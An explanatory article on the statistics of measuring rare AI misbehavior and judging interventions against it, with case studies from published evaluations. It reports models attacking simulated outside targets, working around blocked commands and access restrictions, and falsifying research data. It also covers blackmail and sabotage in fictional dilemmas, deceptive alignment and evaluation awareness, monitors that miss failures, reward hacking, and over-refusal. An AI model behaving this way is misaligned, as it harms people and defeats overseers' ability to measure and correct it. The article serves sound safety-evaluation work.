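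Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond the task to attack simulated outside targets. In its reasoning, it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger of real attacks. The institute hasn't yet determined how much this belief affects the model's actions.

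The effect can also vary between behaviors. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception. A correction measured on one behavior may therefore be wrong for another.

Correcting a test result for evaluation awareness requires both the share of runs affected and the size of the effect, but developers tend to report only the share. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found awareness linked to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

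### Users who try again, and failures that come in bursts

The query mix also depends on the model's own responses. Suppose that people who want malicious software used to ask once and give up, but a new model's refusals annoy them into trying ten times each. The share of such requests rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Even if the new model complies with one in 2,000 of these requests instead of one in 1,000, their contribution to the overall misbehavior rate rises from one per million to about five. Replaying old conversations would give an estimate of 0.5 per million, because those conversations don't include users' reactions to the new model's refusals.

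The prediction would be even further off if users learned which wordings work. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can make a harmful response thousands of times more likely. But some users may give up sooner or switch to another service. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of conversation didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This suggests that such reactions matter little for the fairly common behaviors they track, but it is weaker evidence about a small number of persistent users.

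Persistent users and automated programs also cause failures to arrive in bursts, which leave the expected number unchanged but make the actual number vary more. If bursts occur independently and a burst contains $s$ failures, the daily count $K$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \mathbb{E}[K]\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}$$

Suppose we expect 2,500 failures a day. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 50, so almost every day has between 2,350 and 2,650 failures. If they come in bursts of 100, the standard deviation is 500. A response team that can handle 3,000 cases a day would practically never be overwhelmed if failures were independent, but would be overwhelmed on about one day in six if they came in bursts.

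A random sample is unlikely to reveal these bursts. A sample of one million messages from a day with 2.5 billion would contain one failure on average, and the chance that it includes two from the same burst is about 2%. Developers can detect bursts by examining all the traffic from the same account as a known failure, or all the traffic that arrived around the same time.

The failure rate can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A measurement from a single week can therefore be far from the long-run average, even if it covers millions of responses. A change in the rate after a release may also have causes other than the new model.

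### Testing on every possible input

The worst mismatch between test and deployment would come from a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. ARC calls such a model deceptively aligned. To catch it, ARC proposes estimating its failure rate on a distribution "wide enough" to give every input that could occur in deployment a nonzero probability.

Suppose the broad distribution $B$ gives every query at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its probability in deployment, so that $B(x) \ge \varepsilon D(x)$. Then

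$$R_B = \sum_x B(x)\,p(x) \;\ge\; \varepsilon \sum_x D(x)\,p(x) = \varepsilon R_D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_D \le \frac{R_B}{\varepsilon}$$

A low enough failure rate on the broad distribution therefore guarantees a low rate in deployment, even if nobody knows what the deployment queries will be. Testers don't need to find the clue that sets off the misbehavior.

But the rate on the broad distribution has to be very low. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, we can only show that the deployment rate is below one in a million by showing that $R_B$ is below one in $10^{15}$. For comparison, the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's benchmark had probabilities of about one in a billion. Long queries can require an even lower $R_B$. If the broad distribution gives each token at least half its deployment probability, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ for a query of 100 tokens is $2^{-100}$, or about one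 in $10^{30}$.

Ordinary sampling can't measure such rates, and a search for failures may never find the clue. Activation methods like QLD may also fail, because they rely on ordinary samples, where a deceptive model would be behaving well. Its activations in those samples might give little sign of what it would do after seeing the clue.

The broad distribution also needs a definition precise enough to calculate with. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could define it, but that model may give almost no probability to the inputs that matter, such as news of events after its training. Failure needs an equally precise definition. ARC suggests asking another model a fixed question about the output, but even one false flag in a billion harmless outputs would hide a failure rate of one in $10^{15}$.

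Finally, a high estimate wouldn't show that the model is dangerous. The inequality gives only an upper bound, and all the failures could come from nonsense strings that no user would type.

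## How can one tell that an intervention reduced a rare behavior?

An intervention is any change meant to lower the behavior rate, such as new training data, a system prompt or a filter. Testers judge whether it worked by comparing the rates before and after it, but chance alone can make two small counts look very different. Suppose a model fails 12 times in 100,000 responses before the intervention and 4 times in 100,000 after it. The observed rate fell by two-thirds, but these counts are weak evidence that the true rate fell at all.

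### Difference or ratio?

If $R_0$ is the behavior rate before the intervention and $R_1$ the rate after it, the rate difference is $R_0 - R_1$ and the rate ratio is $R_1/R_0$. In the example, the estimated difference is 8 per 100,000 and the estimated ratio is 0.33.

The difference between the rates before and after an intervention determines how many failures it prevents. At 2.5 billion messages a day, cutting the rate from 10 to 5 per million prevents 12,500 failures a day, while cutting it from 1 to 0.1 per million prevents 2,250. The second intervention has a lower ratio of new rate to old, 0.1 instead of 0.5, but prevents less than a fifth as many failures.

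The ratio of the two failure rates is easier to apply to deployment than their difference. If dangerous prompts are 1,000 times as common in a test set as in ordinary traffic, both rates and their difference will be about 1,000 times too high, but the ratio will still be right. This holds only if harmless prompts cause almost no failures and the test has the same mix of dangerous prompts as real use.

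### An exact test for two counts

Suppose for now that every response comes from a new prompt and that the judge makes no mistakes. With $n$ responses from each model, the failure counts $K_0$ and $K_1$ nearly follow Poisson distributions with means $nR_0$ and $nR_1$. Testers don't know either rate, but they can look at how the total number of failures, $k = K_0 + K_1$, splits between the two models. Given the total, each failure independently has probability

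$$\frac{nR_1}{nR_0 + nR_1} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{R_1}{R_0}$$

of coming from the new model. If the intervention did nothing, $\rho$ is 1 and the failures split like coin tosses. When the new model has fewer failures, the two-sided p-value is

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{K_1} \binom{k}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

For 12 failures against 4, the p-value is 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820)/65,536, or 0.077. An intervention with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 7.7% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

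The approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{K_1}{K_0}\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{K_0}+\frac{1}{K_1}}\right)$$

which runs from 0.11 to 1.03. The intervention may have removed almost 90% of failures or none. An exact interval, calculated by applying Clopper-Pearson to the new model's share of the failures, is slightly wider, from 0.08 to 1.10.

Other reasonable tests give different p-values for the same counts. The "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.049. A one-sided exact test, which considers only reductions, gives 0.038. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) reports a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate. Mid-p tests at the 5% level typically kept false alarms to 5% or less in 90% to 95% of those combinations. Mid-p is therefore a defensible choice, but testers need to choose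 it before they see the counts.

If there are fewer than six failures before the intervention, the exact test can't reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, even with no failures afterward. Five failures followed by none give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. Six followed by none give 0.031, but the exact confidence interval for the ratio of the failure rates (after to before) still extends up to 0.85, so the true reduction could be as small as 15%.

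Testers often have more data on the old model than on the new one. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) adjusts the test for this by setting the new model's expected share of the failures to $n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ instead of one-half. Suppose the old model failed 40 times in a million responses and the new one never failed in 100,000. If the two models had the same failure rate, each failure would have a 10 in 11 chance of coming from the old model, so the chance that all 40 did would be 2.2%. Unlimited data on the old model at the same failure rate would lower this only to 1.8%, because we would still expect only four failures in the new model's 100,000 responses.

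### How many failures a fair test needs

Let $\mu$ be the expected number of failures before the intervention. The logarithm of the estimated ratio then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/\mu + 1/(\rho\mu)}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) at the two-sided 5% level, the true logarithm has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu = \frac{2.80^2\,(1 + 1/\rho)}{(\ln\rho)^2}$$

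For a halving, this is 7.85 × 3/0.48, or about 49. The exact test needs slightly more.

| True reduction | Expected failures before | Samples per model, rate of 1 in 10,000 | Samples per model, rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 15 million | 1.5 billion |
| 20% | 355 | 3.55 million | 355 million |
| 50% | 49 | 490,000 | 49 million |
| 75% | 20 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 100% | 8 | 80,000 | 8 million |

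(The last row uses the exact test, because the formula doesn't work when no failures remain.)

Tests that are too small also exaggerate the reductions they detect. With 12 failures before the intervention, the exact test is significant only if there are three or fewer afterwards. An intervention that really halves the rate would reach significance only by chance, and it would then seem to have cut the rate by at least 75%.

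### Giving both models the same prompts

Sending the same prompts to both models removes some of the noise. If each model gives one response per prompt, only prompts on which the two results differ provide evidence of a change. Suppose the old model's 12 failures and the new model's 4 include three prompts on which both failed. That leaves nine prompts on which only the old model failed and one on which only the new model did. The same coin-toss calculation for nine against one gives a p-value of 0.021 instead of 0.077.

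With rare failures, the overlap is usually smaller than that. In the toy population, where 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of 0.1, a prompt that has caused a failure has only a 10% chance of causing another on the next try, even if the model hasn't changed. Pairing helps much more when testers take many responses per prompt.

Suppose an intervention halves the elicitation probability of every risky prompt in the toy population, and testers take 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. About ten of the prompts are risky, so the old model fails about 100 times and the new one about 50 times. If each model gets its own random set of prompts, one set may include more risky prompts than the other, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the new failure rate to the old runs from about 0.20 to 1.28. If both models get the same prompts, this source of error cancels and the interval runs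 from 0.36 to 0.69.

It cancels only because the intervention affects all risky prompts equally. If the intervention instead blocks half of them completely and leaves the rest unchanged, the estimate depends on how many of the ten it blocks. The interval is then about 0.25 to 1.0, even with the same prompts.

A paired cluster bootstrap, which keeps both models' responses to each resampled prompt together, works in both cases, so testers don't need to know which applies. But if the new model never fails, every recalculated ratio is zero, and the bootstrap can't show how uncertain the estimate is. Testers can instead count how many prompts had fewer failures after the intervention and how many had more. If all ten risky prompts had fewer, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.002.

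Bowyer and colleagues present a Bayesian method for small paired tests. It starts with a uniform prior for each AI model's success rate and allows the two models' results on the same question to be correlated. To fit it, they draw 10,000 pairs of rates from the prior and weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. This would fail for rare behavior. Only one pair in a million has both rates below one in 1,000, so the draws would almost certainly include no plausible pair.

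In live traffic, a developer can randomly assign each user to one of the two models, since both can't easily answer the same messages. Random assignment keeps weekly changes in the mix of queries from biasing the comparison. Since one user may cause many failures, the analysis should resample users instead of messages.

### Importance sampling with two models

A good proposal distribution greatly reduces the number of samples these comparisons need. In the earlier example, 900 samples were enough to measure a rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10%. Two such measurements, one before the fix and one after, have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one-third.

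But the ideal proposal, as Angell and colleagues define it, depends on the model being tested, so one that suits the old model may not suit the new one. Suppose the old model fails once in a million responses, always by complying immediately. Safety training cuts this to 0.1 per million, but the new model also writes a warning and then complies 0.4 times per million, so training has halved the total failure rate. A proposal built from the old model produces immediate compliance in 10% of samples, but a warning followed by compliance in only one sample per billion. In a test of 900 samples, almost certainly all the failures would be immediate compliance, and the training would seem to have removed 90% of failures.

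A pooled proposal reduces this risk. Testers build a second proposal from the new model and draw half the samples from each:

$$Q_{\text{pool}}(o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q_{\text{old}}(o) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q_{\text{new}}(o)$$

They then divide by $Q_{\text{pool}}$ when calculating every weight, regardless of which proposal a sample came from. If the second proposal produces the warning-first failures 10% of the time, 900 pooled samples include about 45 failures of each kind. The estimates are then close to 1 and 0.5 per million, with relative errors of about 15% and 12%. Testers can use the same responses for both models, because only the weights differ:

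$$\hat R_0 - \hat R_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{old}}(o_i) - P_{\text{new}}(o_i)}{Q_{\text{pool}}(o_i)}\,B(o_i)$$

The judge therefore labels each response only once.

Pooling does little harm even if one proposal is useless. $Q_{\text{pool}}$ is always at least half of either proposal, so no weight can be more than twice what it would be under the better one. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) proves a related bound for a refined version of the method, which uses the fact that each proposal's probabilities sum to 1. When half the samples come from each of two proposals, this version's variance is at most twice what testers would get by drawing every sample from the better one, and they don't need to know which one is better. Pooling still can't reveal failures that neither proposal produces.

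When the proposal is over queries instead of responses, testers can focus on queries where the two models are likely to differ. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derive the best sampling distribution for comparing a baseline with a challenger. For a rare behavior with random responses, it is approximately

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\sqrt{p_0(x) + p_1(x) - 2\,p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}$$

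where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two models' elicitation probabilities. A query on which both models always fail gets almost no samples, since it contributes nothing to the difference. In experiments on spam filtering and two prediction tasks, this approach needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to pick the better of two models. Errors in those tasks were much more common than the failures considered here, and testers would have to estimate $p_0$ and $p_1$ first.

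Such estimates can come from earlier versions of the same model. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a predictor on the failures of an agent's weaker, earlier versions and used it to choose test situations for the final agent. For a simulated humanoid that typically fell once in 110,000 attempts, they needed 15,000 attempts to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They acknowledge that this works only if the final agent fails in similar ways to the earlier ones. If the predictor misses some kinds of failure, a limited test will often underestimate the rate.

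They also tried simply rerunning the situations in which an agent had failed during training. One of five humanoid agents no longer failed in any of those situations, although it still failed in others. Developers who train a model on its known failures and then test it on the same ones can therefore see no failures even if the overall failure rate has barely changed.

### When the intervention changes the judge's errors

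If the judge has the same sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ for both models, its false flags largely cancel in the difference between the flagged rates:

$$F_0 - F_1 = (s + c - 1)(R_0 - R_1)$$

They don't cancel in the ratio. In the earlier example, halving the true rate of 100 per million lowered the flagged rate by only 4%, giving a ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.5.

An intervention may also change how the model writes, and therefore how often the judge makes mistakes. If the false-flag rate in that example drops from 10 to 9 in 10,000 because the new model's harmless responses are easier to recognize, the flagged rate falls by 100 per million. That is more than the drop of 90 per million that would come from eliminating every real failure.

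Changes in style can also hide real failures. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. People who labeled the rewritten responses agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful responses when they read like stories, up from 12% before. If an intervention only taught a model to write this way, the judge would catch 27% fewer harmful responses. The effect varied by judge. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses but flagged more harmless ones.

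Safety training often makes models more apologetic, which can also affect the results. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), apologetic wording misled most of the judges tested, and adding it changed a model's win rate by around 6%. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to mislead, so a judge that agrees with people on the old model's responses may still compare the old and new models unfairly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the responses, and warns that a model may seem robust only because judges miss harm in its style of response. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that reported improvements may come from judge errors.

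Correcting for judge error can make the comparison worse if testers measure the errors on only one model. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same $s$ and $c$ to both models gives

$$\hat R_0 - \hat R_1 = \frac{\hat F_0 - \hat F_1}{s+c-1}$$

Dividing by a positive number smaller than 1 magnifies the difference without changing its sign, so if the difference in flagged rates has the wrong sign, the corrected difference will too.

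Fiedler simulated this problem with two models whose true accuracy differed by five percentage points. The judge's quality, $s+c-1$, was 0.3 for the first model and varied for the second. The shared correction's error grew as the gap in quality grew. When the gap reached 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its 95% intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++, which used human labels for each model's own responses, stayed comparatively accurate.

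Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, decided whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the final answer. Only Qwen's responses had human labels for the shared correction, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
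|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels gave the difference between the models the wrong sign because the judge recognized 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction kept the wrong sign and magnified the error. PPI++ got the sign right, but its estimate of the difference was three times too large, and its interval excluded the true value.

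Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's quality differs between the models, which would have revealed the problem in biology. But on math questions, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost tied. These experiments measured right answers, which are common. When harm is rare, even a tiny change in the false-flag rate can be larger than the effect being measured.

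Human readers can avoid much of this problem if they label the flagged responses from both models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. They also need to read a random sample of unflagged responses from both, in case the judge misses a larger share of the new model's failures. Testers can adapt the method of Eiras and colleagues by rewriting confirmed failures from the old model in the new model's style and checking whether the judge still flags them.

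### Picking the best of many interventions

Developers usually try several interventions and keep the one with the fewest failures, which favors lucky results. Suppose they test 20 interventions, none of which has any effect, and each test has five expected failures. The chance that a given test shows one failure or none is

$$e^{-5}(1 + 5) \approx 4.0\%$$

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. More often than not, then, the best of 20 useless interventions seems to reduce failures by at least 80%. On average, the best test shows 1.4 failures, an apparent reduction of 72%.

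The simplest remedy is to test the winning fix again on fresh prompts. If the fix is useless, the expected number of failures is still five, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over. Developers can use small tests to narrow down the candidates and save most of the budget for this final comparison.

Small random tests may not narrow down the candidate versions of a model much. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent, and 36 never failed in random tests, so these tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Tests guided by a failure predictor found a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

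If developers want to draw conclusions from all 20 tests without repeating any, they need a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each. Even if no failures occur after the intervention, a test can then meet the threshold only if there were at least ten failures before it, instead of six. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) also uses the coin-toss test, and accounts for which p-values each comparison can produce. With only four failures in total, for example, the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/16. Such a comparison can't cause a false alarm at a strict threshold, so developers can sometimes leave it out when counting the tests for the correction.

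When developers choose an intervention because the judge flags fewer responses, they may favor a model whose failures the judge tends to miss. The same judge will miss such failures again in the final test, even on fresh prompts. The final test should therefore use a judge that played no part in training or selection, or human readers, because a different judge may miss the same failures.

Failure rates can also vary by chance between training runs on the same data, because the starting values or the order of the examples differ. Suppose a training method has no effect on average, but the logarithm of the rate ratio varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single run then has an 8% chance of at least halving the rate, even if testers measure it perfectly. The average over five runs has only about a one in 1,000 chance of showing a halving. One run is enough to decide whether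 to release that model, but supporting a claim about the method requires several runs and a comparison with models that had the same amount of extra training without the safety data, since any further training can change the rate.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A statistically significant reduction can be too small to matter, so testers should state the smallest worthwhile reduction before they begin. If they decide that the rate has to fall by at least half, the whole interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one has to lie below 0.5. For an intervention that removes 75% of failures to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard, the testing before the intervention has to be large enough to produce about 82 failures on average, compared with 20 to show any reduction.

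Evaluators also have to check what the intervention made worse. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. If an intervention prevents one failure per million requests but raises the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 1.2%, it causes about 2,000 more needless refusals for every failure it prevents. This increase is easy to measure because refusals are fairly common. Testing the model with and without the intervention, on about 43,000 harmless requests each, gives an 80% chance of detecting it.

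Other rare harms are more difficult to check. If a second harmful behavior occurs five times before the intervention and nine times after it, the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.42), but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.6 to 5.4, so the rate could have risen fivefold. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling when the rate hasn't changed, testers need about 33 expected failures from each model. At a rate of one in 10,000, that is 330,000 responses per model. The 490,000 needed to detect a halving of the original behavior would also be enough for this check, if the prompts are suitable for eliciting the second behavior too.

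## Do published reductions stand up?

Developers usually report a reduction in misbehavior as a percentage. If they also publish the counts, readers can use the formulas from the previous section to see how much of the change could be chance. An interval marked "calculated" below comes from the published counts and does not appear in the original report. The rarest behavior below occurred about once in 1,600 tasks, which is still far more common than one in a million.

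### A clearer instruction

The reduction with the strongest support came from changing the prompt rather than the model. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges. According to OpenAI, this fell to 2 of 500 after the testers reworded the task to rule out internet access more explicitly. That is a 97% reduction, with a calculated 95% interval of 86% to 99%.

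The same model produced both sets of runs, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge being equally accurate for two models. OpenAI's summary omits the number of different challenges the runs covered. If there were only a few, the interval should be wider. But if the testers tried both wordings on the same challenges, repeated runs on a few challenges are unlikely to be enough to explain 60 failures against 2.

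The size of the remaining risk is less certain. The calculated interval for the failure rate after the rewording is 0.05% to 1.4%. It applies only to a simulation, and Astra often suspected that the situation was simulated. Many real users also won't think to rule out a dangerous shortcut in advance.

Apollo Research's test of Astra shows an even larger drop, this time between models. In the simulated research task, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. We calculate a reduction of 99.2% to 99.7%. The unequal sample sizes make sense, because 100 runs are enough to measure a rate of 36% but would probably have shown no failures for Astra. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. Astra falsified nothing, though we would expect 34 failures at its earlier rate.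 The explanation therefore worked in this task, and we calculate that it reduced the failure rate by at least 88%.

However, all these runs come from one of Apollo's six environments, and OpenAI's summary gives no counts for the other five.

### Half as many serious flags

In the largest comparison of the two models, OpenAI gave both the 54,218 simulated coding tasks described earlier. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. The calculated interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%, and the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

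Both models were tested on the same tasks, so a test that used the pairing would probably give a smaller p-value. Tasks from the same employee may resemble each other, which could weaken the result, but the variance would have to be about 3.5 times as large before the interval included zero reduction.

Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain the drop either. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's written reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

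A bigger concern is that the monitor raises false flags. OpenAI says the monitor's highest severity level has only ever been triggered by mistake or in artificial tests. If 14 flags on each side were false, for example, the real reduction would be 66% instead of 53%.

Missed failures could have the opposite effect. The monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught a 30% smaller share of Astra's serious actions than of Sol's, the corrected reduction would be only about 33%, and its interval would just reach zero. The reduction would disappear if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch Astra's serious actions as Sol's. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognizable without the reasoning, which makes such a large gap less likely for those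 actions.

The evidence is fairly good that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on tasks like these, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI altered everything from the composition of the training data to the grading of the model's work. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Sol | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
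| Trying to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Unintended outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same, with the safety instructions that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Less serious flags in simulated coding | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

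The two rows on office tasks show why the "before" condition matters. The default instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, more than halve Sol's failure rate but barely change Astra's. A developer who quoted the 82% reduction would be taking credit for failures the instructions already prevented, so the relevant figure for users is 63%.

The reductions to zero come from tests that target specific failures. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after earlier models misbehaved during similar hacking tasks. It didn't build training tasks to match the test, but it cautions that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks.

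Tests built around an old model's failures can make any different model look better. Suppose two models each always fail on 1% of prompts, and the two sets of prompts are unrelated. If testers collect 100 prompts on which the old model fails, the new model will fail on about one of them. The failure rate appears to fall by 99%, even though the models are equally bad. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests have this problem, because the prompts came from attackers trying to defeat earlier GPT models. The coding simulation largely avoids it, because nobody chose the tasks for being difficult.

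### Sensitive conversations

The size of the improvement is much less clear in OpenAI's 2025 report on conversations about mental health. The intervention was an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, which the company deployed on October 3, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI says the update reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. It measured the change in three ways:

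| Subject | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI reports the automated results as compliance scores. For psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. Each automated test had more than 1,000 conversations, which gives calculated intervals for the three reductions of 86% to 91%, 51% to 69% and 91% to 96%. Sampling error is therefore too small to explain why the automated results differ so much from the clinicians'.

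The methods used different conversations and different baselines. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to elicit bad responses, which can exaggerate an improvement. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The smaller reductions they found could be consistent with the live-traffic figures if August's GPT-5 handled these subjects worse than GPT-4o did, but OpenAI doesn't give the failure rates needed to check this.

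Without those rates, we can't calculate an interval for the clinicians' results either. The 39% reduction comes from 677 responses. These probably include both models, because the counts for the three subjects add up to 1,814, matching the "more than 1,800" responses that clinicians reviewed. With an even split between the models, the interval for the reduction would be 26% to 50% if clinicians disapproved of 50% of GPT-4o's responses. If they disapproved of only 10%, it would run from a 64% reduction to a 3% increase.

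The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If two experts make independent mistakes at the same rate, 74% agreement means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. If the clinicians disapproved of 40% of GPT-4o's responses and 24.4% of the new model's, correcting for their errors would give true rates of about 36% and 13%, and the reduction would rise from 39% to 63%. But some of the disagreement may reflect different views of good care, and those responses would have no single correct label.

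The live-traffic estimates are closest to what developers want to know, but they are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that its system for finding these rare conversations has to accept false positives to catch a useful share of the real ones. The company had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which could have changed the mix of conversations each model handled. For self-harm and suicide, OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction to the new model and additional safeguards together, so the model's own contribution is unknown.

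The percentages also don't show how many bad responses the update prevented. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 0.01% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 250,000. A 65% reduction would prevent about 16,000 bad responses a day if the old model handled 10% of those messages badly, but about 1,600 if it handled 1% badly.

All three methods showed an improvement in all three subjects, so the update probably helped. The headline reduction of 65% to 80% is an estimate from one method, and the true reduction could be well outside that range.

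### Training on cases like the test

A reduction can be large and real on the test but have little effect elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three situations. The researchers then trained it on several sets of examples:

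| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

According to the introduction, the advice examples reduced the rate "to zero", but other figures in the paper imply a rate of about 1%. Leaving out one step in preparing the examples raised the rate to 19%, and the paper credits that step with a 19-fold reduction. The difference between zero and 1% matters for a model that faces many such situations.

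The main text mentions error bars but doesn't give the number of runs. The drop from 22% to 15% would be statistically significant only with at least about 235 runs of each model. The drop to 1% would be significant with far fewer. More runs would make the test rates more precise, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves in other kinds of dilemma.

Kutasov and colleagues checked this with a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on the audits, although its training data was much smaller and never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

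If situations like those in the test accounted for 5% of a model's misbehavior in use, eliminating misbehavior in them would reduce the total by only 5%. Training on those situations also makes a low test score weaker evidence about the model's general behavior. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky for this reason.

The models in the original test had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have been in that training data. But small details of the story still affected the result. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so testing only with the name Claude would understate how often it misbehaves in other roles.

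The advice result is good evidence that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't establish a 95% reduction outside the test, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behavior that their evaluations miss.

### The best of 150 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to fix ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions.

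The researchers report how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. When the score is the share of good responses, this equals the percentage reduction in failures. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. These are geometric means over several benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero.

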